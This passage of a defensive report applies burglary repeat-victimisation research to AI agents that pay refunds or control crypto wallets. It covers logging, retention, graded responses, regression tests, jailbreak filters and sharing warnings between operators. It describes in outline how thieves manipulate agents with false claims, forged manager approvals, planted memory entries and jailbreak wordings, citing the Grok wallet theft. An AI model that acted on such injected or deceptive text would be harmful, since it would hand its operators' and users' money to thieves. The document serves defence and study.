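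This list is designed to explain one incident at a time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes that task from finding patterns across many incidents, and treats what reports should contain as an open question. To recognise returns, the operator also has to link each theft to any earlier one it resembles and note whether the text was an exact copy, a close variation or only the same kind of story.

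### Failed attempts and time at risk

Suppose a shop loses money to 4 thefts in 200 attempts in March, rewrites its agent's instructions, and then suffers 2 thefts in 20 attempts in April. Thefts halved, but the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 10%. These figures are no evidence that the repair worked. They also don't prove that the agent became weaker, since an unchanged rate of 2% would produce at least two successes in 20 attempts about 6% of the time.

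The operator needs to log requests the agent refused, payments a limit stopped, and cases the agent passed to an employee. Many of these will come from honest customers, so somebody has to check a sample for deception, using the same standard for successful and failed requests. It also makes sense to count each conversation as one attempt, however many messages it contains, because one persistent customer could otherwise be mistaken for a series of attacks.

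Calculating a repeat rate also requires knowing how long each agent was exposed to theft. Suppose 50 agents run for a year, or 18,250 agent-days, and suffer 20 thefts. Five of these come within 30 days of an earlier theft from the same agent. The 30-day periods after thefts cover 500 agent-days, counting overlaps once.

In the periods soon after a theft, there were 5 thefts in 500 agent-days, or 1 per 100. In the remaining 17,750 agent-days there were 15, or about 0.085 per 100. The risk is about 12 times as high soon after a theft, although some of that difference may reflect lasting weakness in the agents affected.

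Suppose the shops had switched their agents off for half of the 500 days while they made repairs. The list of thefts would be the same, but the five repeats would have happened in only 250 days at risk. The rate would then be 2 per 100 agent-days, or about 24 times the rate elsewhere. If the agents' workloads vary a lot, the number of conversations is a better measure of exposure than the number of days.

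### How counting rules hide repeats

Even a complete log can give misleading totals. When a respondent to the British Crime Survey described a series of similar crimes, the statisticians counted at most five of them. Farrell and Pease (2007), in *The sting in the tail of the British Crime Survey*, found that this cap reduced the 2005–06 survey's count of personal crimes by 52% and of property crimes by 15%.

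The statisticians used the cap because a few people suffer very large numbers of crimes, and the national estimate can jump depending on whether the sample includes them. In January 2019 the Office for National Statistics replaced the limit of five with one based on the 98th percentile, the number of incidents that 98% of series do not exceed. For violence, this limit has varied between 9 and 20. The new method, which also adjusted the survey's weights slightly, raised the estimate of violent incidents for the year to March 2018 by 13.3%, but the estimated number of victims by only 0.4%.

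The newer cap still leaves many incidents uncounted. Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds* (VAWG is violence against women and girls) describes research on 19 years of survey data, in which capping reduced the count of serious domestic violence by 59% for women and 5% for men.

Operators have less need to cap the number of thefts they count per agent, because their logs are not samples. A cap could also hide whether a repair worked. If thefts from one agent fall from 20 a month to 10, a cap of five would give the same figure both times. Capping has a similar effect on figures for violence in England and Wales. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting*, most capped trends in non-domestic violence follow the share of people who become victims, while uncapped trends follow the number of crimes per victim.

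Reporting periods cause a different error. If a thief robs an agent on 28 December and again on 4 January, two annual reports will each show a single theft. Suppose two thefts are g days apart and the earlier one is equally likely to fall on any day of a reporting period of W days, where W is longer than g. The chance that the period ends before the later theft is

g / W.

Two thefts 12 days apart would fall in different reports 40% of the time if each report covered 30 days, and about 3% of the time if each covered a year.

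Farrell, Sousa and Weisel used three years of burglary records from Baltimore, Dallas and San Diego to measure how the length of the observation period affects the number of repeats captured. A one-year period captured 42% more repeats than a six-month period, and the full three years captured 57% more than one year. The share of burglaries that counted as repeats in one month's data was only 33% to 38% of the share in a year's data. They suspect the long-term increase is somewhat overstated, because some records grouped all the flats in a building under one address.

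An operator can avoid splitting a series of thefts across calendar periods by looking back a fixed number of days from each theft. The log must go back at least that many days before the counting starts, or repeat thefts from its early months will look like first offences.

The definition of a repeat also matters. *A Review of Personal Recurrent Victimization* (Krushas, Kulig and Goslar) covers five overlapping terms for people who suffer more than one crime. *Measuring recurrent victimization* (Tura, Buil-Gil and Adeniyi, 2026) applies several definitions to the same 32,410 people in the 2019/20 crime survey.

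| Definition of a recurrent victim | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Two or more incidents | 7.8% |
| Three or more incidents | 3.5% |
| Four or more incidents | 2.0% |
| Two or more types of crime | 4.8% |
| Three or more types of crime | 1.0% |

About 39% of the people with at least two incidents suffered only one type of crime, so a count of crime types would leave them out. An operator needs those cases to find out whether thieves reuse a method.

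Tura and colleagues also compared how well different definitions and statistical models identify risk factors. They advise against the common approach of treating roughly the top 10% as recurrent victims and analysing them with a simple yes-or-no model. But they judged each approach against the average of all 21 models they ran, so their test measures agreement with the other models more than accuracy.

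If two operators both defined a return as, for example, "a further theft from the same deployment within 365 days", they could at least compare their figures. They could then report separately how many of those thefts used the same method.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, but the requirement doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover most of the operators discussed here. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article prescribes specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't specifically require logs to include failed attempts or the account that received a payment.

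Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. As passed in 2024, the Act also sets a six-month minimum for businesses that use high-risk systems.

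In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. An agent that decides who gets a loan could fall under the rules, but an ordinary refund or shopping agent probably would not.

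A system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some operators, including companies that build an agent on their own general-purpose model, to keep data the Office needs to check their compliance. Such an order could preserve evidence during an investigation, but it isn't a general duty to log thefts.

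### How long to keep the records

The log has to last long enough for somebody to discover the theft and for the thief to return. In the invented case, a shop that deleted conversations after 30 days would lose the March conversation on 2 April. The shop discovered the theft on 24 March, so it would have time to save a copy. If the courier had taken 35 days to reply, the shop would have had nothing to compare with the April claim.

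Ezell and colleagues report that under Anthropic's policy in 2025, ordinary inputs and outputs were kept for 30 days and detected violations for up to two years. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage from the start for agents that can make purchases through a user's accounts. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing, so those customers would have to keep logs themselves.

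The added risk after a crime usually fades quickly, but late returns happen. Schnell's *Don't call it a comeback!* examined 342,690 serious assaults in Chicago and found that the risk at the same place was highest within a week, followed by a longer period of lower risk. The second theft from Grok's wallet came more than a year after the first, so a log kept for only six months would no longer have included the first theft.

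One reasonable compromise is to keep full conversations for 90 days and a short record of each theft, with its attack text, for two years. The operator could also keep brief records of failed attempts for two years, without customers' names, so that it can still calculate success rates. The exact periods should depend on how long the operator usually takes to discover a theft. A company that checks refunds only once a quarter needs to keep full conversations for more than 90 days.

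Storage costs are unlikely to determine whether a business keeps text logs. A shop with 25,000 conversations a month, at 20 kilobytes each, produces half a gigabyte of text a month. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a year of conversations would cost about 12 cents a month to store. Screenshots cost more. If a shopping agent saves 50 megabytes of them per task, 25,000 tasks a month would produce 15 terabytes in a year, which would cost about $300 a month to store at the same price.

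Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health information, and nearly all the customers are honest. A shopping agent's log may reveal most of what its user buys. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of data to the risk of the activity, and giving each person who consults the log only the detail they need. For example, an analyst calculating repeat rates could work with totals, while an investigator could request the identity behind a particular theft.

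Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymous identifiers for users and sessions. These must stay the same from one visit to the next so that a return can be recognised. A shop could replace each card number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key, so that the same card always produces the same code. Anyone with the key could calculate the codes for all possible card numbers and find the matches, so the shop should store the key separately from the log.

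The theft records also need protection because they show which agents paid, how much, and what text persuaded them. Fraudsters buy lists of past victims to get roughly the same information.

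## Responding to a first loss, and what to remember

An operator who has recorded a theft must decide what to change, how quickly, and for how long. Police forces and councils have faced these decisions about burglary since the 1980s, and researchers have evaluated more than 30 projects that tried to stop one crime from leading to another. Nobody has published a comparable trial with AI agents, so advice about them has to come from burglary research, simple models and tests of filters.

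### What prevention projects achieved

The best-known project began in 1986 on Kirkholt, an estate of 2,280 council homes near Rochdale in northern England. The estate had about 25 burglaries a year for every 100 homes. To find out how the burglaries happened, the team started by interviewing 76 convicted burglars from the Rochdale area, 237 victims on the estate and 136 of the victims' neighbours (Forrester, Chatterton and Pease, 1988, *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale*).

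The project based its response on these answers. Burglars usually got in by the first route they tried. In 22% of burglaries they pushed a door until it gave way, so a better lock on the old frame would have achieved little. About half of the burglaries involved cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. After each burglary, the project strengthened the entry points that burglars used and had the meter replaced. It also asked the residents of about six neighbouring homes to watch the burgled one, which was called "cocoon watch", and offered those neighbours better security too.

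Forrester, Frenz and colleagues (1990), in *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project*, compared the estate with the rest of its police sub-division.

| Year | Burglaries on Kirkholt | Burglaries in the rest of the sub-division |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 512 | 2,843 |
| 1987 | 317 | 2,880 |
| 1988 | 170 | 2,311 |
| 1989 | 145 | 2,160 |

If burglary on Kirkholt had fallen only as fast as it did nearby, the estate would have had about 389 burglaries in 1989. It had 145, or 63% fewer.

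It is less clear which part of the project reduced burglary. Repeat burglaries fell to zero within five months, but Forrester and colleagues could not show that repeats had fallen by more than burglary in general, partly because neighbours had also received new locks. Critics said that general improvements to the estate explained the drop. Pease, who worked on the project, cites a later analysis in which the decline followed the protection of burgled homes rather than the general improvements. Others credit the meters alone or the cocoon watch alone.

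Police in Huddersfield later graded their response by the number of crimes a victim had suffered. According to Farrell and Pease, a first crime led to a "bronze" response, a second to "silver" and any further crime to "gold", with more resources at each step. The scheme aimed to catch offenders as well as keep them away (Anderson, Chenery and Pease, *Biting Back*, 1995). A gold response could include the loan of detection devices (*Crime victims biting back*, Times Higher Education).

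One such device was a silent alarm, which alerts the police without warning the burglar. Huddersfield police lent these for six weeks at a time to people who had been burgled at least twice in the past year. Pease reports that 24 of 171 installations, or 14%, led to an arrest. Elsewhere in the force, officers placed alarms based on their own assessment of risk, and only 4% led to an arrest. Huddersfield's rate had also been 4% before the project. The arrests are few, but they suggest that a record of recent burglaries predicts where a burglar will come next better than an officer's judgement.

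*Preventing Repeat Victimization* (Grove, Farrell and colleagues, 2012) is the most thorough review of such projects. It covers 31 evaluations, 22 of them about home burglary. In the 26 that counted crimes, crime fell by an average of 21.7% relative to a comparison group. That average treats small and large projects alike. When the reviewers gave more weight to more precise results, the reduction was about 15%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. Only 4 of the 27 results in that analysis were statistically significant on their own.

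Farrell and Pease reproduce a chart from Grove and Farrell's *Once bitten, twice shy* (2012) showing that burglary fell in 17 of 24 projects. If the projects had no effect and burglary had an even chance of falling in each, it would fall in 17 or more only about 3% of the time.

Repeat crimes fell by 60% on average in the nine projects that measured the change. Most projects did not count repeats in their comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also notes that none of the 19 burglary studies behind the main result chose its areas at random. The projects probably reduced burglary by closer to 15% than to the 63% on Kirkholt.

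### Why copies of Kirkholt disappointed

Pease, Ignatans and Batty write in *Whatever happened to repeat victimisation?* that many of the copies failed because nobody carried out the plan. In the 12 projects for which Grove and colleagues had data, crime fell more where a larger share of the eligible homes or businesses received protection. A straight line through the 12 results suggests that a project achieves nothing until it protects about 22% of eligible properties, but the line fits loosely and the reviewers warn against reading it literally. Some projects fell short in very basic ways. In one that the reviewers left out, police officers declined to carry out the security surveys on which everything else depended.

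Other projects copied Kirkholt's locks but not the interviews that had led to them. Tilley's *After Kirkholt* (1993) describes the original project as a careful diagnosis followed by a response designed to fit it. Grove and colleagues found that some later projects installed the usual security hardware without checking whether it suited the local burglaries. Some also had to protect elderly people and single mothers, whether or not they had ever been burgled. Projects that mainly gave victims advice tended to do badly because many victims never acted on it.

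On the New Parks estate in Leicester, repeat burglaries fell by half but burglary as a whole rose by 17.5% relative to the comparison area. A shop that judged a repair only by whether the same agent lost money again could similarly miss a rise in its total losses.

Operators of agents can easily copy the wrong thing too. Suppose one shop stops false refunds by making its agent check courier records. Another shop adds the same check, but its thieves claim the goods arrived broken, so the check doesn't help. The second shop would have done better to copy the first shop's method of reading the conversations, finding where the agent gave in and closing that route. Adding "beware of fraud" to an agent's instructions probably helps about as much as leaflets helped burglary victims.

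### The value of speed

In the boost example used earlier, each theft directly causes 0.6 further thefts on average, and the added risk fades at a rate of b = 2 a month. After t months, the share of those direct follow-on thefts still to come is

exp(−bt) = exp(−2t).

A complete fix at that point prevents all of these.

Follow-on thefts cause further thefts, which come later. If we count the whole series, the share still to come after t months is exp(−(b − a)t), where a = 1.2 is the amount each theft adds to the monthly rate. This share falls more slowly, at a rate of 0.8 a month. The table compares the two boost figures with the flag case, in which the agent has a constant risk of theft and we count the thefts in the following year.

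| Time from theft to complete fix | Direct follow-ons prevented (boost) | All follow-ons prevented (boost) | Next year's thefts prevented (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 94% | 97% | 99.7% |
| A quarter of a month (just over a week) | 61% | 82% | 98% |
| One month | 14% | 45% | 92% |
| Three months | 0.2% | 9% | 75% |

An operator rarely knows which case applies. Fixing the problem quickly works well in either case, and a late fix is still worth making because the risk may have been there all along. Three months without another incident is not enough evidence that the danger has passed or that the repair can be dropped.

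These times start at the theft, and operators often don't discover it until most of that time has passed. The shop in the logging example took 21 days to discover its March loss. By then only 25% of the direct follow-ons were still to come, so even an instant repair would have prevented few of them. If the shop had checked courier records automatically and noticed the loss after three days, 82% would still have been to come, so it would gain more from faster discovery than from faster repairs.

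A partial measure can reduce further losses until the repair is complete. Suppose an operator notices a theft at once, within minutes halves the agent's chance of yielding again, and completes the repair a month later. The temporary measure prevents half of the 86% of direct follow-ons that would have come in that month, and the repair prevents the 14% that would have come later, for a total of 57%. A complete fix after just over a week would prevent only slightly more. The temporary measure has to work, however. Pease mentions burglary victims who had only a cornflake packet in their broken window when the burglar came back.

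Extra protection against a boost can also end fairly soon. Pease and colleagues see this as one advantage of concentrating on recent victims, because police can move scarce equipment from one victim to the next. With b = 2, an alarm kept in place for six weeks, as in Huddersfield, would cover 94% of the direct follow-ons. Six weeks would not be enough against a false entry in an agent's memory, which stays dangerous until somebody deletes it.

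### Who should get the protection

Pease illustrates the case for protecting victims first by imagining an area of 10,000 homes. Burglars enter 100 of them in a year and return to ten of those. Protecting 100 homes chosen at random would prevent about one burglary, while protecting the 100 already burgled could prevent ten.

Critics object that this approach gives every offender "one free go". Pease and colleagues reply that it still allows protecting everyone in advance where that is affordable. Often it is not affordable, and if only one household in ten ever suffers a crime, nine tenths of the spending goes to homes that did not need it.

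The objection is stronger for agents, because many fixes are easy to copy from one agent to another. A locksmith has to visit each house, but a company that runs 40 refund agents can give all of them a new courier check in an afternoon, and should do so after the first theft from any of them. The argument for favouring past victims still applies to protection that costs money or annoys customers each time, such as having an employee approve every refund. An operator would want to use such protection only where the risk is highest.

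### A graded response for agents

The Huddersfield scheme could be adapted for refund agents roughly as follows. Nobody has tested this version, and the thresholds are only a starting point.

| Thefts in the past year | On the day of discovery | For at least six weeks, and until tests show that the fix works |
|---|---|---|
| One | Save the conversation and the agent's memory. Cancel approvals and saved addresses that the thief left behind. Delete false memories. | Lower the limit on the kind of payment the thief obtained. |
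| Two | Do the same, and try the attack on the operator's other agents. | Have an employee approve every payment of that kind. Set a silent alert for the thief's known cards and addresses. |
| Three or more | Stop the agent from making payments of that kind. | Restore the permission only after many attacks on a copy have failed. Try to identify the thief. |

A silent alert would work like the Huddersfield alarms. If a known card appears again, the agent carries on politely, the payment is held for review, and an employee receives a message. If the agent refused outright, the thief would learn which detail to change. Holding the payment also lets the shop learn more about the thief without losing another $45.

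A very busy agent would never leave the top level if the operator only counted thefts. For such agents, it makes more sense to track thefts per 10,000 conversations and move up a level when that rate rises well above normal.

Agents that control crypto wallets need the strictest response after a single theft, because the next theft may take everything and nobody can reverse it. The operator should remove the agent's power to send money before investigating, since a day without trading is likely to cost much less than a second theft.

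### Filters that learn from a few examples

A thief who has found a wording that works will probably try small variations of it, so blocking only the exact text achieves little. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to stop a whole family of attacks from one or a few examples. The attacks were jailbreaks, not attempts to steal from agents.

Peng and colleagues took six known ways of writing jailbreaks and gave the defender a few successful examples of each. In a step they call "proliferation", another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each method, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful request. In their best defence, they trained a filter on the imitations and ordinary harmless messages. The filter reads each message before the main model does.

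Given one example of each attack method, this filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three models. The reduction was 93.6% for altered versions that the defender had not seen, such as those with the request in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. With all the imitations, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 12% without any.

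A simpler defence used a language model to write text patterns to block. After one example, it also cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse against altered versions. An operator who responds to a theft by banning certain phrases should likewise expect the ban to work better against repeats of the attack than against variations on it.

A reduction of 93.6% may not stop a persistent thief. Suppose a wording works 50% of the time without the filter, and the filter cuts the success rate of altered versions to about 3.3%. If attempts were independent, a thief who tried 20 versions would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as with one unfiltered attempt. The filter helps much more if the operator also counts blocked attempts and responds to them.

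The best filter barely affected honest users. Peng and colleagues set it to refuse about as many messages as before, and refusals of ordinary messages to ChatGPT rose only slightly. They acknowledge that this result may be partly due to training the filter on messages from the same collection.

A refund agent presents a harder problem, because a thief can write exactly what an honest customer would, such as the routine complaint "My parcel never came." A filter trained on false claims would either miss them or turn away people whose parcels really are missing. Filters are better suited to attacks that look unusual, such as hidden instructions in a web page or a forged message from the company. To catch a plausible lie, the agent needs evidence that the thief can't control, such as the courier's record.

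Peng and colleagues also say that the approach suits cases where a single failure does little harm, because the filter can't learn from an attack until somebody has suffered it. That covers a $45 refund but not a wallet that a thief can empty in one transfer. They assume that the defender can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is often the hardest part for a shop. An attacker who knows how the filter learns may also be able to design attacks that evade it.

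Companies now also use filters to protect agents, and these stopped most of the automated attacks in the coding tests described earlier. But those tests did not show how quickly a filter adapts after a new theft, and no published study appears to have measured this for agents that handle money.

Attackers can also exploit automatic learning. If the filter is trained on every reported theft, someone could file false reports full of phrases that honest customers use, and the filter would start to block those customers. An employee should confirm that money was lost before an example is used for training, and the operator should test each new version of the filter on ordinary requests before using it.

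### Keeping a fix through a rewrite

A fix can disappear when engineers change something else, as Bankr's block on Grok did when the company rewrote its agent. Regression tests guard against this.

The operator should turn each past theft from an agent into a test. The operator saves the attack text, the contents of the agent's memory at the time and the state of the order or wallet, and writes down what should happen, for example "no payment leaves the account". The test runs on a copy of the agent with pretend money. It should run whenever the model, instructions, tools, memory system or permissions change. It should also run about once a week, because the model's provider may update the model even when the operator has changed nothing.

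One run of each test is not enough, because the same attack can fail once and work the next time. If an attack still works 5% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 19 times out of 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the operator needs n runs such that

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives n = 59. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. If each run costs one cent, running 200 old attacks 100 times each would cost $200. That is cheap compared with most thefts from wallets, though a small shop might run its full set only after major changes.

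Replaying the exact text of an old attack is a weak test once the engineers have seen it, because a filter or a new line in the agent's instructions may block that text and nothing else. The operator can use a language model to write variations, as Peng and colleagues did, and withhold some of them from whoever writes the fix. The test set should also include legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass every theft test.

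Some tests should skip the model. If a spending limit or a list of approved recipients is supposed to work whatever the model decides, the tester can send the payment system the kind of order a manipulated model would send, and check that it fails. For Bankr, a tester could have sent a command as though from Grok's account and checked that no money moved.

The tests can disappear in a rewrite too. They should be kept separately from the agent's code, and one named person should have to approve removing any of them. Farrell and Pease describe a similar difficulty with burglary prevention projects, whose protection is hard to maintain when short-term funding runs out. People easily forget why a fix exists while it is working, because there are no thefts to remind them.

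### What the agent itself should remember

An agent with persistent memory could keep its own notes on thieves, much as a shop assistant would remember a man who claimed that three parcels were lost. But an attacker can plant false entries in that memory, and could use notes meant to protect the shop to steal from it.

If the agent's note about the theft quotes the thief's message, the agent will reread that message every time it retrieves the note, and the same wording may fool it again. The full text belongs in the operator's log, where employees can read it and use it in tests. The agent needs only a short instruction, such as "check courier records before refunding this card".

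Who can write the notes matters more than what they contain. If the agent writes them from its conversations, a thief can dictate one, such as "this customer has passed all checks". The record of thefts is safer in a separate database that the agent can't change. An employee, or ordinary code acting on a confirmed loss, adds each entry with its source, date and expiry. If an entry turns out to be false, the operator can find it and delete everything based on it.

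The agent doesn't need to read the database. Before a payment, ordinary code can look up the card or address and return either "pay as usual" or "hold for review". If the agent can't see a customer's history, nobody can talk it into revealing that history to someone else or persuade it that the history is a mistake.

This design takes away some of the agent's judgement. An assistant who remembered the man with the three parcels might notice that the fourth claim repeated the same story under a different name. A lookup by card number would miss that. The operator can partly make up for this by having a separate program compare new claims with old attack texts, as long as that program can only request reviews, not make payments.

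### False accusations

Even an accurate system will mostly flag honest people if thieves are rare. Suppose a shop has 25,000 conversations a month, 50 of them with returning thieves. Its matching system recognises 80% of the thieves and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. It will flag 40 thieves and about 250 honest customers, so 86% of the people it flags are honest.

Some people on the list will share a card with a relative, live at an address that a thief once used or have a recycled phone number. Others may be victims themselves, because a thief who makes a false claim in someone else's name puts that person on the list. A spiteful competitor could do this on purpose to a shop's best customers.

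The shop should therefore check a match rather than refuse the refund outright. Contacting the courier might delay an honest customer's refund by two days, which is a small injustice, but it would keep a thief from getting anything. If the shop refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away six honest people for every thief. The shop should also tell customers how to contest a decision, and delete entries once they no longer predict anything, perhaps after a year for small refunds.

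Better evidence helps more than a bigger list. If the shop counted only matches on the account that received the money, and ignored names and internet addresses, the rate of wrong matches might fall from 1% to 0.1%. The shop would then flag 25 honest customers instead of 250. It would probably also miss some of the thieves, but it would have much less personal information to store.

### When new identities are free

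The simplest response to a theft is to block the thief's account. This works only if a new account costs the thief more than it earns. Suppose opening one takes a dollar's worth of effort and yields one $40 refund before the shop notices. Blocking the account after every theft then reduces the thief's profit per theft from $40 to $39.

New crypto addresses are free, and a program can create thousands in a second. A list of bad addresses may help trace stolen money, but it won't stop an attacker from reaching an agent that accepts orders from any address.

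A known thief can always come back under a new account, so the shop can't effectively treat known thieves any worse than it treats strangers. To be strict with thieves, it has to be strict with everyone new, including honest newcomers, because at first it can't tell them apart from a thief with a fresh account.

The price can be estimated. Suppose 1,000 new customers a month ask for a $40 refund, and 30 of them are lying. If the agent pays them all, the shop loses $1,200. If an employee checks every claim at a cost of $2, the shop spends $2,000 to save $1,200, and 970 honest people wait for their money. The check pays for itself only if the share of false claims exceeds

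cost of a check / value of a refund = 2/40 = 5%.

If the agent can instead query the courier's database for 5 cents, the break-even share drops to about 0.1%, and honest customers barely notice the check. Cheaper checks therefore help newcomers most, because the shop no longer needs to know who they are.

If checks remain expensive, the shop could review every refund for new accounts and pay refunds automatically once a customer has made a few purchases without a dispute. But thieves can build up a good record too. If three $5 purchases raise the automatic limit to $200, a thief can profit by spending $15 on them. The limit should rise by no more than it would cost a thief to build up the record. Honest customers build the same record at no extra cost, because they wanted the goods anyway.

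A shop could also ask newcomers for a deposit, or for a card checked by a bank. A $50 deposit makes new identities expensive for a thief, who forfeits the money after each theft, while an honest customer gets it back. But it keeps out people who don't have $50 to spare, and many others will go to a shop that doesn't ask for one. Checked cards exclude people without a bank account and require the shop to hold more personal data.

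New residents gained less from the Kirkholt project than their neighbours did. People who had lived in their home for about a year or less made up 21% of burglary victims before the project, but nearly half two years into it. Fewer of them were probably being burgled than before, because the total number of burglaries had fallen so far. Forrester and colleagues found that these residents were no more careless than others about securing their homes. The staff suspected that people could not watch out properly for neighbours they did not recognise, and began working on ways to introduce new residents to their neighbours.

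## Sharing warnings between operators

Neighbours on the Kirkholt estate could watch a burgled home because they lived beside it. The owner of a refund agent usually doesn't know which other shops run a similar agent or which of them have lost money. A thief can therefore rob a dozen companies in the same way without anyone connecting the thefts.

### Why one operator can't see a near repeat

If 40 shops use the same ready-made refund agent, a thief could rob 12 of them once each over 30 days. Each of the 12 would have one theft in its log and, if it calculated correctly, a repeat rate of zero.

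A near repeat is a pair of thefts, so nobody can recognise one without seeing both thefts. Twelve thefts at twelve different shops form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and no shop's own records contain any of them. If half of the shops pool their records, the pool will contain about six of the thefts, which form 15 pairs, or 23% of the total. In general, if a share s of operators take part, the pool contains roughly s² of the pairs, which is 81% when 90% of operators take part and 1% when 10% do. A new sharing scheme will therefore seem almost useless to its first members, who may give up before it is large enough to work.

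### How a warning could work

No operator appears to have published results from a warning scheme for agents that handle money, so the procedure below is a proposal. It starts with the shop from the logging example, which paid $45 for a parcel that had in fact arrived.

An employee confirms the loss, works out why the agent paid and writes the warning, but another company may notice the problem first. For example, a card company can see one card collecting refunds from several shops.

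Before sending the warning, the employee removes the customer's and shop's names, the address, the order number and the card number. Small details can still identify the shop, so "a refund for goods" is safer than "a refund for a bonsai tree". Other operators need to know the model, template and tools, the kind of payment, the dates of the theft and its discovery, what persuaded the agent, and which repair worked. The log record already contains most of this.

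The attack text is harder to share, because recipients need it to test their agents but thieves want it too. One solution is to send every operator a description of the attack and give the text only to those with similar agents. Alternatively, a sharing centre could keep the text and run it against a copy of each member's agent, so that no member reads it.

The centre also has to decide who receives the warning. It could keep a list of the model, template and tools that each member uses, but anyone who stole the list would know which attack to try on which shop. It is safer to send the description to every member and have each member's software compare it with their own agents.

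An operator with several agents should first test those with the most to lose. A rough score is

priority = exp(−d) × L,

where d is the distance from the robbed deployment and L is the amount a thief could take before anyone noticed. Take an attack that uses a forged approval from a manager. A refund agent identical to the robbed one, with $500 at risk, scores 500. A wallet agent with a different model and different instructions might have a distance of 1.79, as in the earlier example. With $10,000 at risk, it scores about 1,670, so the operator should test it first even though the attack is less likely to work on it.

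The test can work like a regression test. The operator should also search old conversations for the same attack method, because it may have already paid the same thief without noticing.

Recipients should then report their results, including cases where the attack failed. If 39 shops test their agents and the attack works on 12, the centre learns that it transfers to about 31% of agents with that template. Researchers currently have no such figure for real deployments.

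A warning about a particular thief could expire after six weeks, the length of a Huddersfield alarm loan, unless the thief returns. A warning about a weakness should stay open until the recipient's agent passes the test, and the operator should then add the attack to its regression tests. If a centre issues ten warnings a week and none expires, its members will have 520 open warnings after a year. With a six-week limit they would have 60, few enough that someone might read them.

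All these steps take time. In the example of 12 thefts, 11 follow the first. If every shop takes part and the thefts are evenly spaced, the number prevented depends on how soon the other shops can repair their agents. If the first shop discovers its loss after three days, and warning the others and repairing their agents takes three more, the warning prevents about 8.8 of the 11 thefts. If discovery takes 21 days, as in the logging example, the warning prevents only 2.2.

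Detecting an incident can be the slowest step in warning others, even at a leading AI company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so sending the warning faster would have made little difference.

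### The channels that exist

As of December 2026, no public channel combines all of these steps. The main candidates differ mostly in whether they collect news, confidential reports or legally required reports.

| Channel | Who takes part | Content | Speed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit | Edited entries, mostly from news reports | After the press | Voluntary |
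| OECD monitor | No membership | Automatic summaries of news | Soon after the press | Voluntary |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that contribute incidents | Anonymised reports | Intended to be rapid | Voluntary |
| Industry sharing centres | Firms in one industry | Confidential threat information | Depends on the members | Voluntary, with some legal protection in the US |
| Planned US government centre for AI | Not yet open | AI security threats | Unknown | Government policy plan |
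| EU reports on high-risk systems | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of awareness | Legal duty, in practice from December 2027 |
| EU reports on the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Serious incidents and corrective measures | Without undue delay | Legal duty |

The two public databases have the broadest coverage. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had compiled reports on 1,140 incidents, while the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month. Both are useful for research, but a refund agent's $45 loss will rarely make the news, so it is unlikely to appear in either.

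MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs the existing channel closest to the proposed procedure. It launched the channel in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). An organisation that submits an incident gets access to anonymised data about others (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). This discourages companies from taking warnings without contributing any. But the shops that would benefit most from a warning have not lost money yet, so they may have nothing to submit.

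The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format that lets security programs exchange information about attacks. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) lists useful things to share: the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a source of shared language. If two shops used the same name for a method, a computer could match their reports more easily, although the catalogue can't show when a thief last used that method.

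An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, passes confidential security information among firms in one industry. Banks have had FS-ISAC since 1999, and retailers and crypto companies have newer centres, such as Crypto ISAC. These centres already have vetted members and staff who handle sensitive reports, so extending their work to attacks on agents would probably be easier than founding a new body. Their main drawback is that firms in different industries use similar agents. An airline, a shop and a bank may all run customer service agents from the same supplier, and a warning from the bank's centre might never reach the other two.

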